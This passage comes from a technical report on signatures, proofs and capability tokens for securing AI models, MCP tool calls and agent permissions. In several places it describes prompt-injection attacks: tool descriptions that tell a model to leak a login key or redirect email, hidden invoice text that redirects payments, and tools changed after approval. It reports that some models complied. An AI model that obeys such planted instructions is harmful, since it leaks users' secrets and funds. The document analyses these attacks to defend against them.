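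Proving only the fine-tuning is a more modest goal. With LoRA, a developer freezes the base model and trains a small add-on, so it updates far fewer weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a system for proving that a developer computed these updates correctly from specified training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also covers which batches of data the developer was allowed to use and how it used them. With such a proof, the bank could show an auditor that it had trained its add-on only on its own invoices, without revealing them. The proof wouldn't cover the base model's training data.

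### What ZKPROV proves

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to avoid the cost by leaving the training steps out of the proof. Their main example is a hospital that lets a company fine-tune a model on its patient records. The hospital puts the records in a tree and signs the root together with a description of the dataset. The company fine-tunes the model and computes how much each weight changed. When a user asks the model a question, the company sends the answer with a proof of four statements:

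1. The hospital signed the description of the dataset.
2. For each layer, the company correctly multiplied the weight changes by a list of pseudorandom numbers and added up the results.
3. The weight changes equal the new weights minus the old ones.
4. The proof belongs to this question and this answer.

Namazi and colleagues say this lets users verify that the company trained the model on the hospital's data. But none of the four statements says so. Suppose a layer has two weights, which were 1 and 2 before fine-tuning, and the pseudorandom numbers are 3 and 1:

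```
                              new weights   changes      sum
trained on hospital records   (1.5, 1)      (0.5, −1)    0.5×3 − 1×1 = 0.5
trained on forum posts        (4, 2)        (3, 0)       3×3 + 0×1   = 9
```

The company could prove the second and third statements in either case, because they hold for any weights. If it has the hospital's genuine signature, it can also prove the first. The formal security argument doesn't exclude this cheat, because a proof counts as forged only if the company uses a description that the hospital never signed. Using a signed description and ignoring the data doesn't count as forgery.

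The fourth statement ties the proof to the text of the answer, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model wrote that text. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining their system with others that prove how a developer trained a model and how the model produced an answer. They also assume that the hospital is honest, both in approving datasets and in creating the system's public settings. The user learns that the company has a signed description of an approved dataset. This may be useful as a claim about the company's access to data, but it doesn't show that the company trained the model on that data.

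The timings are hard to interpret. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 800 biomedical questions and ran their tests on a MacBook Air. They report that making a proof took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, and that checking it took 0.43 and 1.06 seconds. But they give exactly the same times for a different experiment, in which they kept 8 layers and increased the number of datasets from one to three. A comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds to make a proof and 1.5 seconds to check it.

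The experiment with several datasets also used only 800,000 weights for each, about a ten-thousandth of the full model. The sub-second figure therefore doesn't show how long a proof over all 8 billion weights would take.

### How large a model the proofs can handle

By October 2026, the largest language model with published timings for proofs of this general kind seems to have had 13 billion weights. What the timings mean depends on what each system proves:

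| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, 2024 | Every training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| ZKPROV, 2025 | A signature on the dataset's description and arithmetic on the weight changes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 to 122 seconds, depending on the test |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | The model's score on an auditor's test | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the parts measured |

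zkLLMPoT proves a model's score on a test without revealing its weights. It doesn't prove how the model was trained, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". The auditor first chooses how to score the model, and the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then runs the model on the texts and proves the score. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took, because the proof doesn't cover training.

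Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately. These took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and checking the proof took less than half a second even for the largest model. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, so an auditor would also have to confirm that this copy matches the model people use.

An auditor could still use such a system to investigate the training data. A model often predicts memorised text unusually well, so the auditor could ask for a proof of how well the model predicts the newspaper's article. A very good score would suggest that the lab had trained on the article or something close to it, even if the lab had changed a few characters first. An ordinary score would be only weak evidence that the lab hadn't, because models don't memorise all their training data.

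## Signed tool definitions, tool calls and model responses

The bank can check its model's files before the clerk opens any invoices, but it can't check payment requests that early, because the model writes them as it works and another program acts on them. Suppose a payments company wrote the bank's payment tool and runs it on the company's server. The bank needs to know that the tool is the one it approved, and the company needs to know that each request came from the bank.

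Most such connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the user's application that communicates with it. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a definition of each one.
2. The application gives the definitions to the model along with the clerk's request.
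3. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, such as an amount and an account number.
4. The client sends this call to the server, which runs the tool's code and returns a result.
5. The model reads the result and writes a response to the clerk.

The model reads definitions and results as ordinary text, so whoever writes them can influence what it does next. There are five things that someone could sign:

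| Signed item | What a valid signature establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The provider published this name, description and input format | Whether the description is honest |
| Tool code | The provider released this program | Whether a remote server is running it |
| Call | The holder of the caller's key requested this action with these arguments | Who intended the action, and whether they were allowed to take it |
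| Result | The holder of the server's key returned this answer | Whether the answer is true |
| Model response | The holder of the model provider's key attributed these bytes to a named model | Which weights produced them |

### How ETDI checks a tool definition

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed an extension to MCP in which providers sign their tool definitions. The name stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. A signed definition of the bank's payment tool might contain:

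```
name:          pay_supplier
description:   Pays a supplier's invoice in euros.
inputs:        account, amount, currency, invoice number
version:       3.2
permissions:   create payments
signature:     made with the payments company's key
```

When the client receives a definition, it verifies the signature with the provider's public key. It then compares the definition with the one the user last approved:

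```
signature invalid                  →  reject the tool
tool not seen before               →  ask the user
same version, same digest          →  accept
same version, different digest     →  ask the user again
newer version                      →  ask the user again
older version                      →  follow the client's own policy
```

If the user approves, the client stores the tool's version, digest and permissions for the next comparison. An old definition keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could bring back a version the provider withdrew because of a flaw. ETDI leaves each client to decide whether to allow the older version.

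Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a document scanner from TrustedSoft. An attacker sets up a server offering a tool with the same name, description and input format, and lists TrustedSoft as the provider. Without signatures, the two tools look identical, and the user or the model may pick the wrong one. With ETDI, the attacker can't sign an altered definition with TrustedSoft's key, so the client rejects it. But the client must already have TrustedSoft's real key. If the attacker registers a similar company name with its own key, the signature will be valid.

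The attacker could also copy TrustedSoft's definition exactly, including the signature, and serve it from another machine. The basic ETDI check would accept it, and the user's documents would go to the attacker. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a similar proposal, lets the provider include a server address in the signed definition so that the client can notice if the definition came from somewhere else. MCPS is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed.

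ETDI also helps when a provider changes a definition after the user has approved it. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration involving a trusted tool for WhatsApp. Researchers connected a second, malicious server to the same application. Its tool had a harmless description at installation, but after the second use the server replaced it with one that manipulated the application into exposing the user's messages. An ETDI client would have found a different digest and asked for approval again.

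Most of this protection comes from the stored digest, which a client could keep even for unsigned definitions. The signature adds evidence that the same provider made the change. Sharif's draft uses both and lets the client warn the user, reject the changed tool or accept it.

Asking again helps only if the user reads the new definition. If harmless changes often trigger warnings, users could learn to ignore the warnings, as with failed file checks. Bhatt and colleagues list this among the problems to solve. They published code to show that ETDI can be built, but they have only argued that it stops these attacks, not tested it.

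### Harmful tools with valid definitions

Signing a tool's definition would not prevent one of the attacks in the ETDI paper. A user approves version 1.0 of a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which may access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the code on its server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The definition still describes version 1.0, so its digest and signature remain valid.

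Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a digest of the tool's API contract, which is a formal description of the requests the tool accepts and the answers it returns. The digest would reveal a change to the format of these requests or answers. But the wallpaper tool can start uploading documents without changing the format.

If a tool runs on the bank's own machines, the bank can check a signature on its code and refuse to run any other version. It would also have to turn off automatic updates. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, note that a common way of starting these tools can fetch the newest version every time. If the tool runs on the payments company's server, the bank sees only the answers and can't tell which code produced them.

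A list of permissions doesn't restrict the code unless something enforces it. MCP lets providers attach hints to a tool, for example that it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog pointed out in March that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The blog recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a restricted environment) when users need a guarantee.

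A tool's description can also contain an attack. Li and Gao wrote a tool that adds two numbers, with a description telling the model to first read the user's private login key and pass it to the tool as an extra argument. A dishonest provider could sign this description, and an ETDI client would verify the signature. Sharif acknowledges the same limit in MCPS, where a signature shows who wrote a tool but not whether it is safe.

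A malicious description can also affect how a model uses other tools. In another of Li and Gao's tests, the adding tool's description contained an instruction to send emails to the attacker's address instead. The model put that address into a call to a separate, legitimate email tool, without calling the malicious one. A currency converter connected to the bank's model could similarly redirect payments, even though the payment tool's definition, code and signature were all genuine.

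Li and Gao tried these attacks on ten combinations of desktop application and model, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually followed the malicious instructions, while GPT-4o ignored them more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes recognised an instruction as abnormal and followed it anyway. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The results still show that the attack works through the meaning of the text, which a signature doesn't change.

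Tool results can also contain instructions. When Li and Gao's tool returned a false error message with a request for a missing argument, the models were generally even more likely to comply. If the server had signed the message, the signature would have been valid.

### How many servers are exposed

Li and Gao also collected 67,057 listings of MCP servers from six public registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries only link to code stored elsewhere, mostly on GitHub. In those four, their scanner found 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code and only 18 with suspicious descriptions. However, a scan can't find a malicious description that a server adopts later.

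The researchers also found 212 servers whose registry listings linked to a deleted GitHub account that anyone could register again. For another 304, the owner had renamed the account, and an attacker could claim the old name. In both cases, the attacker could then put a malicious server at an address that the registry still listed. The figures count servers that someone could have hijacked, not attacks.

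If clients remembered the original provider's key, signatures would help against takeovers of abandoned accounts, because the new owner wouldn't have that key. Signatures would help less if clients recognised providers by account name, which is the same kind of weakness that exposed npm packages to takeover.

Li and Gao also searched 5,659 example configurations on one registry and found nine GitHub access tokens that server owners had published by mistake, five of which still worked. An attacker could have used those five to alter legitimate servers. As with the leaked Hugging Face tokens, automatic signing might not have protected against this.

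Many servers also lack authentication, a more basic protection. Sharif cites a TapAuth scan of 518 production servers, 41% of which had none.

### What MCP requires

The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, requires none of these signatures. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next version for 30 March 2027. Sharif wrote in August that servers still send tool definitions unsigned, and that neither clients nor servers sign their messages. MCP connections over the internet normally use TLS, the encryption that protects websites, which stops outsiders from altering a message on the way but leaves no signed record that either side could later show to anyone else.

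The July version tightened the rules for logging in. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), clients must now check which service issued a login code before using it. Servers also return their tools in a fixed order, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list no longer varies between connections. This should make it easier for clients to compare a list with a stored digest, although they are not required to. A draft extension for transferring files includes an optional SHA-256 digest for each file.

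The project also has its own registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025. At launch, it required publishers to prove that they controlled the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. This makes it harder to list a server under someone else's name, but it isn't a signature on the tool definitions, which the client gets directly from the server.

The NSA recommends adding signatures, expiry times and protection against replayed messages to sensitive MCP traffic. Signing may become more common if MCP develops as older software ecosystems did. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) observes that npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, began very open and adopted stronger signing after attackers abused them.

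### Signing one payment

Suppose the clerk asks the model to pay an €800 invoice, and the bank signs the call using the method in Sharif's draft. Simplified, with line breaks and spaces added, the calculation is:

```
M = {"arguments": {"account":  "IT60X…3456",
                   "amount":   "800.00",
                   "currency": "EUR",
                   "invoice":  "4471"},
     "tool":         "pay_supplier",
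     "tool_version": "3.2"}

h = SHA-256(M)

P = {"message_hash": h,
     "nonce":        n,
     "passport_id":  id,
     "timestamp":    "2026-12-04T10:15:00Z"}

s = Sign(sk, P)
```

M is the tool call. Its digest h covers the arguments, so nobody can change the amount without changing h. Sharif's format has no separate field for the tool's version, so the bank adds it to the call. The nonce n is 16 random bytes that the bank uses only once. The passport is a certificate that connects the bank's public key to its software, and sk is the matching private key.

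As with the files in a manifest, both sides have to write the fields in the same order, or their digests will differ. Numbers cause a similar problem because some programming languages write 1.0 as "1" and others as "1.0". Sharif therefore uses a standard that sorts fields alphabetically, removes spaces and allows only one way to write each number.

When the call arrives, the payments company's server:

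1. checks that the timestamp is no more than five minutes old, allowing one extra minute for inaccurate clocks;
2. checks that it hasn't seen the nonce before;
3. checks the bank's certificate;
4. computes h again from the call it received and verifies the signature;
5. stores the nonce.

Suppose an attacker attempts a replay attack by copying the whole message and sending it again two minutes later, hoping that the supplier will be paid twice. The signature is valid and the timestamp is recent enough, but the server rejects the copy because it has already recorded the nonce. After ten minutes, the timestamp would be too old, and changing the nonce or the timestamp would invalidate the signature. The server therefore needs to store each nonce for only about six minutes.

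Sharif requires servers to recognise copied messages by storing each message's nonce. Storing whole messages would not be enough, because the draft uses ECDSA, in which a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). If (r, s) is valid, so is (r, q − s), where q is a fixed public number. Anyone can therefore turn one valid signature into another without the private key, and a server that compared whole messages would treat the modified copy as new.

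None of this stops the bank's own software from ordering the same payment twice. Suppose the connection fails after the server has paid but before the bank receives the result. If the client tries again, it signs a new call with a new nonce, and every check succeeds. NSA warns that MCP doesn't ensure that repeating a call has no further effect. The payment tool therefore needs a rule against paying two calls with the same invoice number.

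Signed calls seem to be in some use already. According to *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another internet draft, a system that includes them was handling production traffic by June 2026.

### What the record proves in a dispute

If the bank later denies ordering the payment, the payments company can produce M, P and s. Anyone with the bank's public key can then verify that someone with the bank's private key signed a request to pay €800 to that account for invoice 4471. The company couldn't have invented the request or changed the amount.

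The timestamp is weaker evidence because the signer supplies it. Someone who stole the key could later sign a request with an earlier date. The company's server would reject an old request on arrival, but a court would have only the company's word for when it arrived. An independent timestamp or an entry in a transparency log would settle this.

The bank also needs evidence, in case the company denies receiving the call. The server could sign its result together with h to show that it answered this particular request. If the result was "paid", the signature would prove that the server returned that answer, but not that the money reached the supplier. The NSA recommends logging the arguments of every call, the parties involved and, where feasible, a digest of the result.

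It is much harder to establish who intended the payment. The model doesn't hold the private key. The client's software signs whatever call the model writes, so the record would look the same in each of these cases:

- The clerk asked for the payment.
- The model misread the invoice and entered the wrong account.
- The invoice contained hidden text telling the model to pay an attacker.
- An intruder on the bank's server used the signing software directly.

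The bank could ask the clerk to approve each payment by signing h with a separate key. An intruder or a confused model could not then complete a payment alone. But the clerk's signature is good evidence of intent only if the screen shows the amount and the account. Three of the four applications that Li and Gao tested hid a call's arguments by default, so a user could see that an email had been sent but not that it had gone to an attacker.

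The record also does not show that the clerk was entitled to approve €800. Showing this requires a separate signed permission, such as the capability tokens described in the next section.

### Signing a model's response

The bank runs its own model, but suppose it sends difficult invoices to a larger model through a reseller. The reply arrives as plain text, so the bank can't tell whether the reseller used the model the bank paid for or a cheaper one, or whether someone changed the text on the way.

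Several internet drafts from 2026 propose that model providers sign their responses. These are individual proposals, not IETF standards. The smallest is perhaps *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), which sets out a short signed receipt that links a decision to a digest of the request. Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, offers a more detailed design based on the methods that mail services use to recognise forged email. The provider attaches a signature, which Flores calls a seal, covering:

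- the provider's name and the model's name;
- a random number that the client chose for this exchange;
- a digest of the request that the provider received;
- the time;
- the exact bytes of the response.

The random number stops an attacker from passing off an old response as a new one. The request digest lets the bank check whether the reseller changed its question. Resellers often add instructions of their own, so a change isn't always a sign of fraud, and Flores has the client report it instead of rejecting the response.

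Many providers send a response as the model writes it, so they can't sign the full text until the response is complete. In this case the provider sends one signature at the start, which doesn't cover the text, and another at the end. The first lets the client reject an unknown provider or model before displaying anything. The client must reject any text that arrives after the final signature.

The client finds the provider's public keys in a signed register, which also lists the models that the provider offers. The provider can declare there that it signs every response, so that a missing signature counts as a failure. It also publishes a digest of its keys under its own web domain. Someone who took over the register could not replace the keys unnoticed, because the new keys wouldn't match the digest.

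Flores explains how signed model responses would expose a reseller that took an order for model X but used the cheaper model Y. The reseller could remove the signature, but the client would notice if the provider had promised to sign every response. It couldn't forge a signature for X without the provider's private key. If it passed on the genuine signature, the client would see that the signature named model Y.

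The evidence may not last, however. If a provider reports that its key was stolen, clients must reject every signature made with that key, whatever the date. This is sensible after a real theft, but a provider could also falsely report one to disown an embarrassing response, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Flores advises anyone who may need the evidence later to keep a copy of the register and the result of the original check.

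### Why the signature doesn't identify the weights

The reseller can't lie about the model without being caught, but the provider can. Let W be the weights of model X, x the bank's request and F the computation that produces a response:

```
what the provider should compute:    y = F(W, x)
what the provider signs:             Sign(sk, "model X", H(x), y)
```

The weights appear in the first line but not in the second. The provider could save money by running a 4-bit copy with weights W′, which would give a response y′. It could then sign "model X", H(x) and y′, and the bank would find the signature valid. Adding the digest of W to the signed fields wouldn't help, because the provider could copy that digest from the model's public manifest while running W′.

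Flores acknowledges that a signature is not evidence that the named model did the computation, and that the design cannot detect a false name. But the signature prevents the provider from denying that it named that model. If a former employee later revealed that the company had been substituting a cheaper model, customers could use the signed responses to prove what it had told them.

An honest provider's signature can also be vague. Providers often use one name for a series of models and update the weights behind it, so the bank would know that one of several versions had answered, but not which. Flores recommends a separate name for every fixed set of weights.

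*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records to tie each output to a specific model version. But a signature on the output can't confirm that that version's weights produced it, however long the chain is. Confirming this requires evidence about the computation, either from the hardware that ran it or from a mathematical proof.

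## Capability tokens that expire

A signed tool call shows whose key signed a payment request, but not whether that party had permission to make it. The payments company could keep an access-control list for each account, naming everyone who may use it and what they may do. When a request arrived, the company would identify the sender and check the list.

Alternatively, the requester could bring the permission along. A capability, as Tallam (2026) defines it in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, is an unforgeable token that both designates a resource and confers the right to use it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientists Dennis and Van Horn. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, compare the two approaches to the rows and columns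 of one table. For the bank, it might look like this:

| | Clerk | Manager | Invoice software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment account | Pay up to €1,000 | Pay any amount | Nothing |
| Invoice archive | Read | Read and write | Read |

An access-control list is a row, which stays with the account or archive, and a person's capabilities are a column, which that person carries. Both hold the same information, but capabilities are easier to delegate. If the clerk wants the invoice software to make one payment and the account uses a list, someone in charge of the account has to add the software and later remove it. A clerk who holds a capability can instead give the software a token for that one payment. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer capabilities for AI agents (models that act through tools) partly because many agents may exist only briefly.

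### The confused deputy

The classic argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in STAT's directory.

Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

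According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. An access-control list would not have helped, because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

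With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would have given it another for the output file. A user with no right to change BILL would have had no capability for BILL to give the compiler.

A model that reads invoices is in a similar position, because it acts with the bank's authority on input that includes text from suppliers. If the bank gives it standing permission to pay anyone, hidden text in an invoice can redirect a payment. If the model has a capability for only one supplier's account, a payment to any other account will fail, even if hidden text names one.

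The comparison is imperfect because the compiler would use each capability at a fixed place in its code. A model with capabilities for several accounts chooses among them each time, and the text it reads can influence that choice. The bank therefore needs to give the model as few capabilities as possible at once.

### Stolen tokens

Most tokens on the web are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. They include most OAuth tokens. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give an application access to, say, a calendar without sharing a password. An attacker who finds a bearer token in a log file can use it until it expires.

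*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) sets out a standard way to tie a token to a key pair instead. The issuer links the token to the client's public key. With each request, the client sends a new proof signed with its private key, so a thief who has only the token can't make the proof. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token.

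An attacker who can run code inside the client doesn't need to steal the key, because the client's own software will sign the proofs. The attacker could also have it sign proofs with future timestamps and use them later from another machine. To prevent this advance signing, the server can require each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server recently issued. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so the bank would still need signed calls to protect the amount and the payee.

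### How to build a macaroon

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The token uses HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a tag. Only someone with the key can compute the tag.

Suppose the payments company issues the bank a macaroon each morning. At 10:15 the bank narrows it so that its invoice software can make one payment to one supplier within 30 seconds:

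```
issued by the payments company at 09:00
   id = a random number                  t0 = HMAC(K, id)
   c1 = payer is the bank                t1 = HMAC(t0, c1)
   c2 = before 18:00                     t2 = HMAC(t1, c2)

added by the bank at 10:15:00
   c3 = payee is IT60X…3456              t3 = HMAC(t2, c3)
   c4 = amount is at most €800           t4 = HMAC(t3, c4)
   c5 = before 10:15:30                  t5 = HMAC(t4, c5)
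   c6 = one payment only, number 5521    t6 = HMAC(t5, c6)

given to the invoice software:  id, c1 to c6, t6
```

Only the company knows K, but the bank can continue the chain from t2 because each tag serves as the key for the next. When a payment request arrives, the company uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with t6. It then checks that the request satisfies all six restrictions.

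Suppose an attacker gets hold of the token and tries to redirect the payment. Changing the payee in c3 would change t3 and every tag after it, so the final tag would no longer match. Deleting c6 would require t5, the HMAC key used to compute t6, which the attacker can't feasibly recover from t6. The attacker can add a restriction naming a different payee and compute a valid t7, but the company would reject the payment because it would then have to go to two different accounts.

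The cryptography doesn't prevent someone from using the token twice, so the company has to keep a record. It should record the number in c6, which nobody can remove from the token. Recording t6 isn't enough, because the holder could add a harmless restriction and get a new tag. The company can delete the record after 10:15:30. The bank also has to protect t2, because anyone who stole it could make tokens for other payees until 18:00.

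A macaroon can also require approval from a third party. For example, the bank might require its approval server to confirm that the clerk has agreed to the payment:

1. The bank picks a new secret key, r.
2. It encrypts r under the macaroon's current tag, so that the payments company can recover it.
3. It encrypts r again for the approval server, together with the condition to check.
4. It adds both encrypted values to the macaroon as a restriction and computes the next tag.
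5. If the clerk agrees, the approval server uses r to make a second macaroon, which can have its own expiry time.
6. The client ties the second macaroon to the first by hashing their tags together, then sends both to the company.

The payments company doesn't need any relationship with the approval server. Because the two macaroons are tied together, a dishonest recipient can't use the approval with a different macaroon.

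Macaroons are fast because they use HMACs. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues tested, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, compared with 458 for an RSA signature. Their main weakness is that checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can make a macaroon with any permissions. This is fine if the payments company checks its own tokens, but the company couldn't safely let other firms check them.

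### Tokens that other parties can check

Birgisson and colleagues also outlined a public-key version. Whoever passes on a permission makes a new key pair, signs the new public key together with any added restrictions, and gives the new private key to the recipient. Biscuit, an open-source token format and Eclipse Foundation project, also uses a chain of signatures. According to Biscuit's documentation, anyone can check a token using only public information, and its holder can add restrictions to it offline. A Biscuit is still a bearer token, according to the documentation of its Haskell library.

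*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds on Biscuit to create the Agent Identity Protocol, which also records who delegated what to whom. Each agent that passes on a permission adds a signed block naming itself, the recipient and the purpose. The agent that does the work can add a final block with a digest of the result and the cost.

| | Who can check it offline | Can the holder narrow it alone? | Visible delegation history |
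|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Whoever has the secret key | Yes | The restrictions, but not who added them |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes | The added blocks, but not necessarily who added them |
| OAuth token | Depends on the format | No | Usually none |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Anyone with the public keys | Yes, in its longer format | Each delegator, recipient and stated purpose |

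The OAuth row follows Prakash's account. In his own comparison of seven properties, only AIP gets full marks, but he chose the properties and designed AIP to have them. AIP's short format is an ordinary signed token for a single step that its holder can't narrow. A verifier can check tokens offline only once it has the public keys, which it may need to fetch from the owner's website.

In one of Prakash's examples, a coordinating agent with a $5.00 limit gives a research agent permission to search and browse, with a 50-cent limit. The research agent then gives a temporary helper permission to search only, with a 10-cent limit. Each limit applies only to its own token. The research agent could create ten helpers with 10-cent limits, and together they could spend a dollar without any token failing its check, so whoever runs the agents has to track total spending.

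Prakash made 600 simulated attacks, 100 in each of six categories, and AIP rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens stopped the attacks in four categories. The other two involved delegating too many times and leaving the purpose blank, which only AIP has rules against. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules. In a trial with two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a process that took about 2.7 seconds.

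Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a similar scheme in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), using Delegation Capability Tokens based on macaroons or Biscuits. In their example, a token lets an agent use a Google Drive server, but only to read files in one folder. Each agent in a chain could add restrictions before passing the token on. They also suggest automatically cancelling tokens along the whole chain if an agent's reputation suddenly falls or it behaves suspiciously. They present these designs as illustrations and didn't build them.

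### How AgentCap authorises a tool call

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built and tested a system that issues a new token for each tool call. Its example policy for bank transfers is close to the macaroon above. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
send_money
   action:             write
   resource:           bank_account/transfers
   allowed purposes:   pay_bill, send_payment
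   trust score:        at least 0.8
   required first:     get_balance
   lifetime:           30 seconds
   budget:             1 call
   protected argument: recipient
```

When the model proposes a call, it also declares a purpose. Software outside the model, the policy engine, then makes seven checks:

1. The system hasn't isolated the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
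3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient, have support from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the declared purpose.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already has valid tokens for any required earlier steps.
7. The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

If the call passes, the policy engine signs a token with these fields:

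- an identifier for the token, and a reference to the audit record of the decision;
- the agent and the session;
- the action, the resource and the declared purpose;
- the agent's trust score when the engine issued the token;
- the issue time, expiry time and call budget;
- the required earlier permissions and the groups of forbidden combinations.

A gateway in front of the tool checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining budget, and whether anyone has revoked it. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match the token.

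An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session, within limits. If a, r, b, e and d stand for the original token's action, resource, budget, expiry time and remaining number of delegations, the new token must satisfy

```
a′ = a     r′ = r     b′ ≤ b     e′ ≤ e     d′ < d
```

A supervisor whose token allows three more calls before 10:20 could give a worker a token for one call before 10:18. The supervisor couldn't narrow a token for a whole archive to one folder, because the new token has to cover the same resource. The holder of a macaroon could make that change.

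The third check is meant to stop attacks like the hidden text in an invoice. AgentCap records where each value came from and rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, but allows one that also appears in the user's request. However, the bank's clerk will often ask the model to pay the attached invoice, and the account number will appear only in that invoice. The bank would have to mark its supplier register as a trusted source, or the check would block ordinary payments.

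### What the AgentCap tests found

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used two public benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the information an agent reads. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks based on only 17 user tasks. The researchers added 51 ordinary tasks of their own to InjecAgent.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack | Change on ordinary tasks |
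|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 69.92% | −2.0 points |

The reductions in attack success are much too large to be due to chance. The smaller differences are harder to interpret because the researchers ran each condition only once. The losses on ordinary tasks were three and seven tasks out of 97 on AgentDojo, and two and one out of 51 on InjecAgent. GPT-5.4 doesn't always give the same answer, so another run could easily shift these figures by a task or two.

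AgentCap still had gaps when GPT-5.4 scored zero. It used the same fixed policies with GPT-4o, and some attacks on that model succeeded because the policy didn't protect an argument or hadn't marked a field as untrusted. Other successful attacks aimed only to change the model's written answer, which AgentCap doesn't check. The researchers left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

AgentCap takes very little time to run. Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds, checking one took 79.9, and checking a chain of three delegations took 151.4. Writing the policies is probably the larger burden. The researchers wrote one for each area of AgentDojo after reading its tool descriptions and user tasks, but a bank wouldn't know every task in advance.

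False alarms could also restrict an agent long after the mistake. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused call multiplies the score by 0.7. Each normal call closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. A single mistaken refusal would lower the starting score to 0.56, and under the example policy the agent couldn't send money again until it had made 79 normal calls.

### How much the token contributes

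Most of AgentCap's success on the benchmarks seems to come from the policy and the argument checks. The token's listed fields don't include the call's arguments, so the token alone doesn't determine who receives a payment. The policy engine checks the recipient before issuing the token, and AgentCap then relies on its own trusted software to pass on the call unchanged.

In a separate test, the full system blocked all three malicious calls. A version with only expiry times and call budgets let eight calls through before its budget ran out. AgentCap stopped attacks about as well as Progent, which checks tool calls against rules the model writes for each task. Progent completed fewer ordinary tasks (68.04% versus AgentCap's 78.35%) because its rules often blocked legitimate arguments.

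Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't report a version of AgentCap with the policy checks but without tokens. When one organisation runs both the policy engine and the gateway, a plain "yes" from the policy engine might work just as well. A signed token is more useful when permissions pass between agents or when the gateway can't consult the policy engine. In tests of delegation and misuse across sessions, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a permission or use it in an unrelated session.

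### What expiry can and can't prevent

Expiry is most useful against forgotten credentials. If the GitHub tokens that Li and Gao found in published configuration files had lasted only an hour, they would probably all have expired before anyone came across them.

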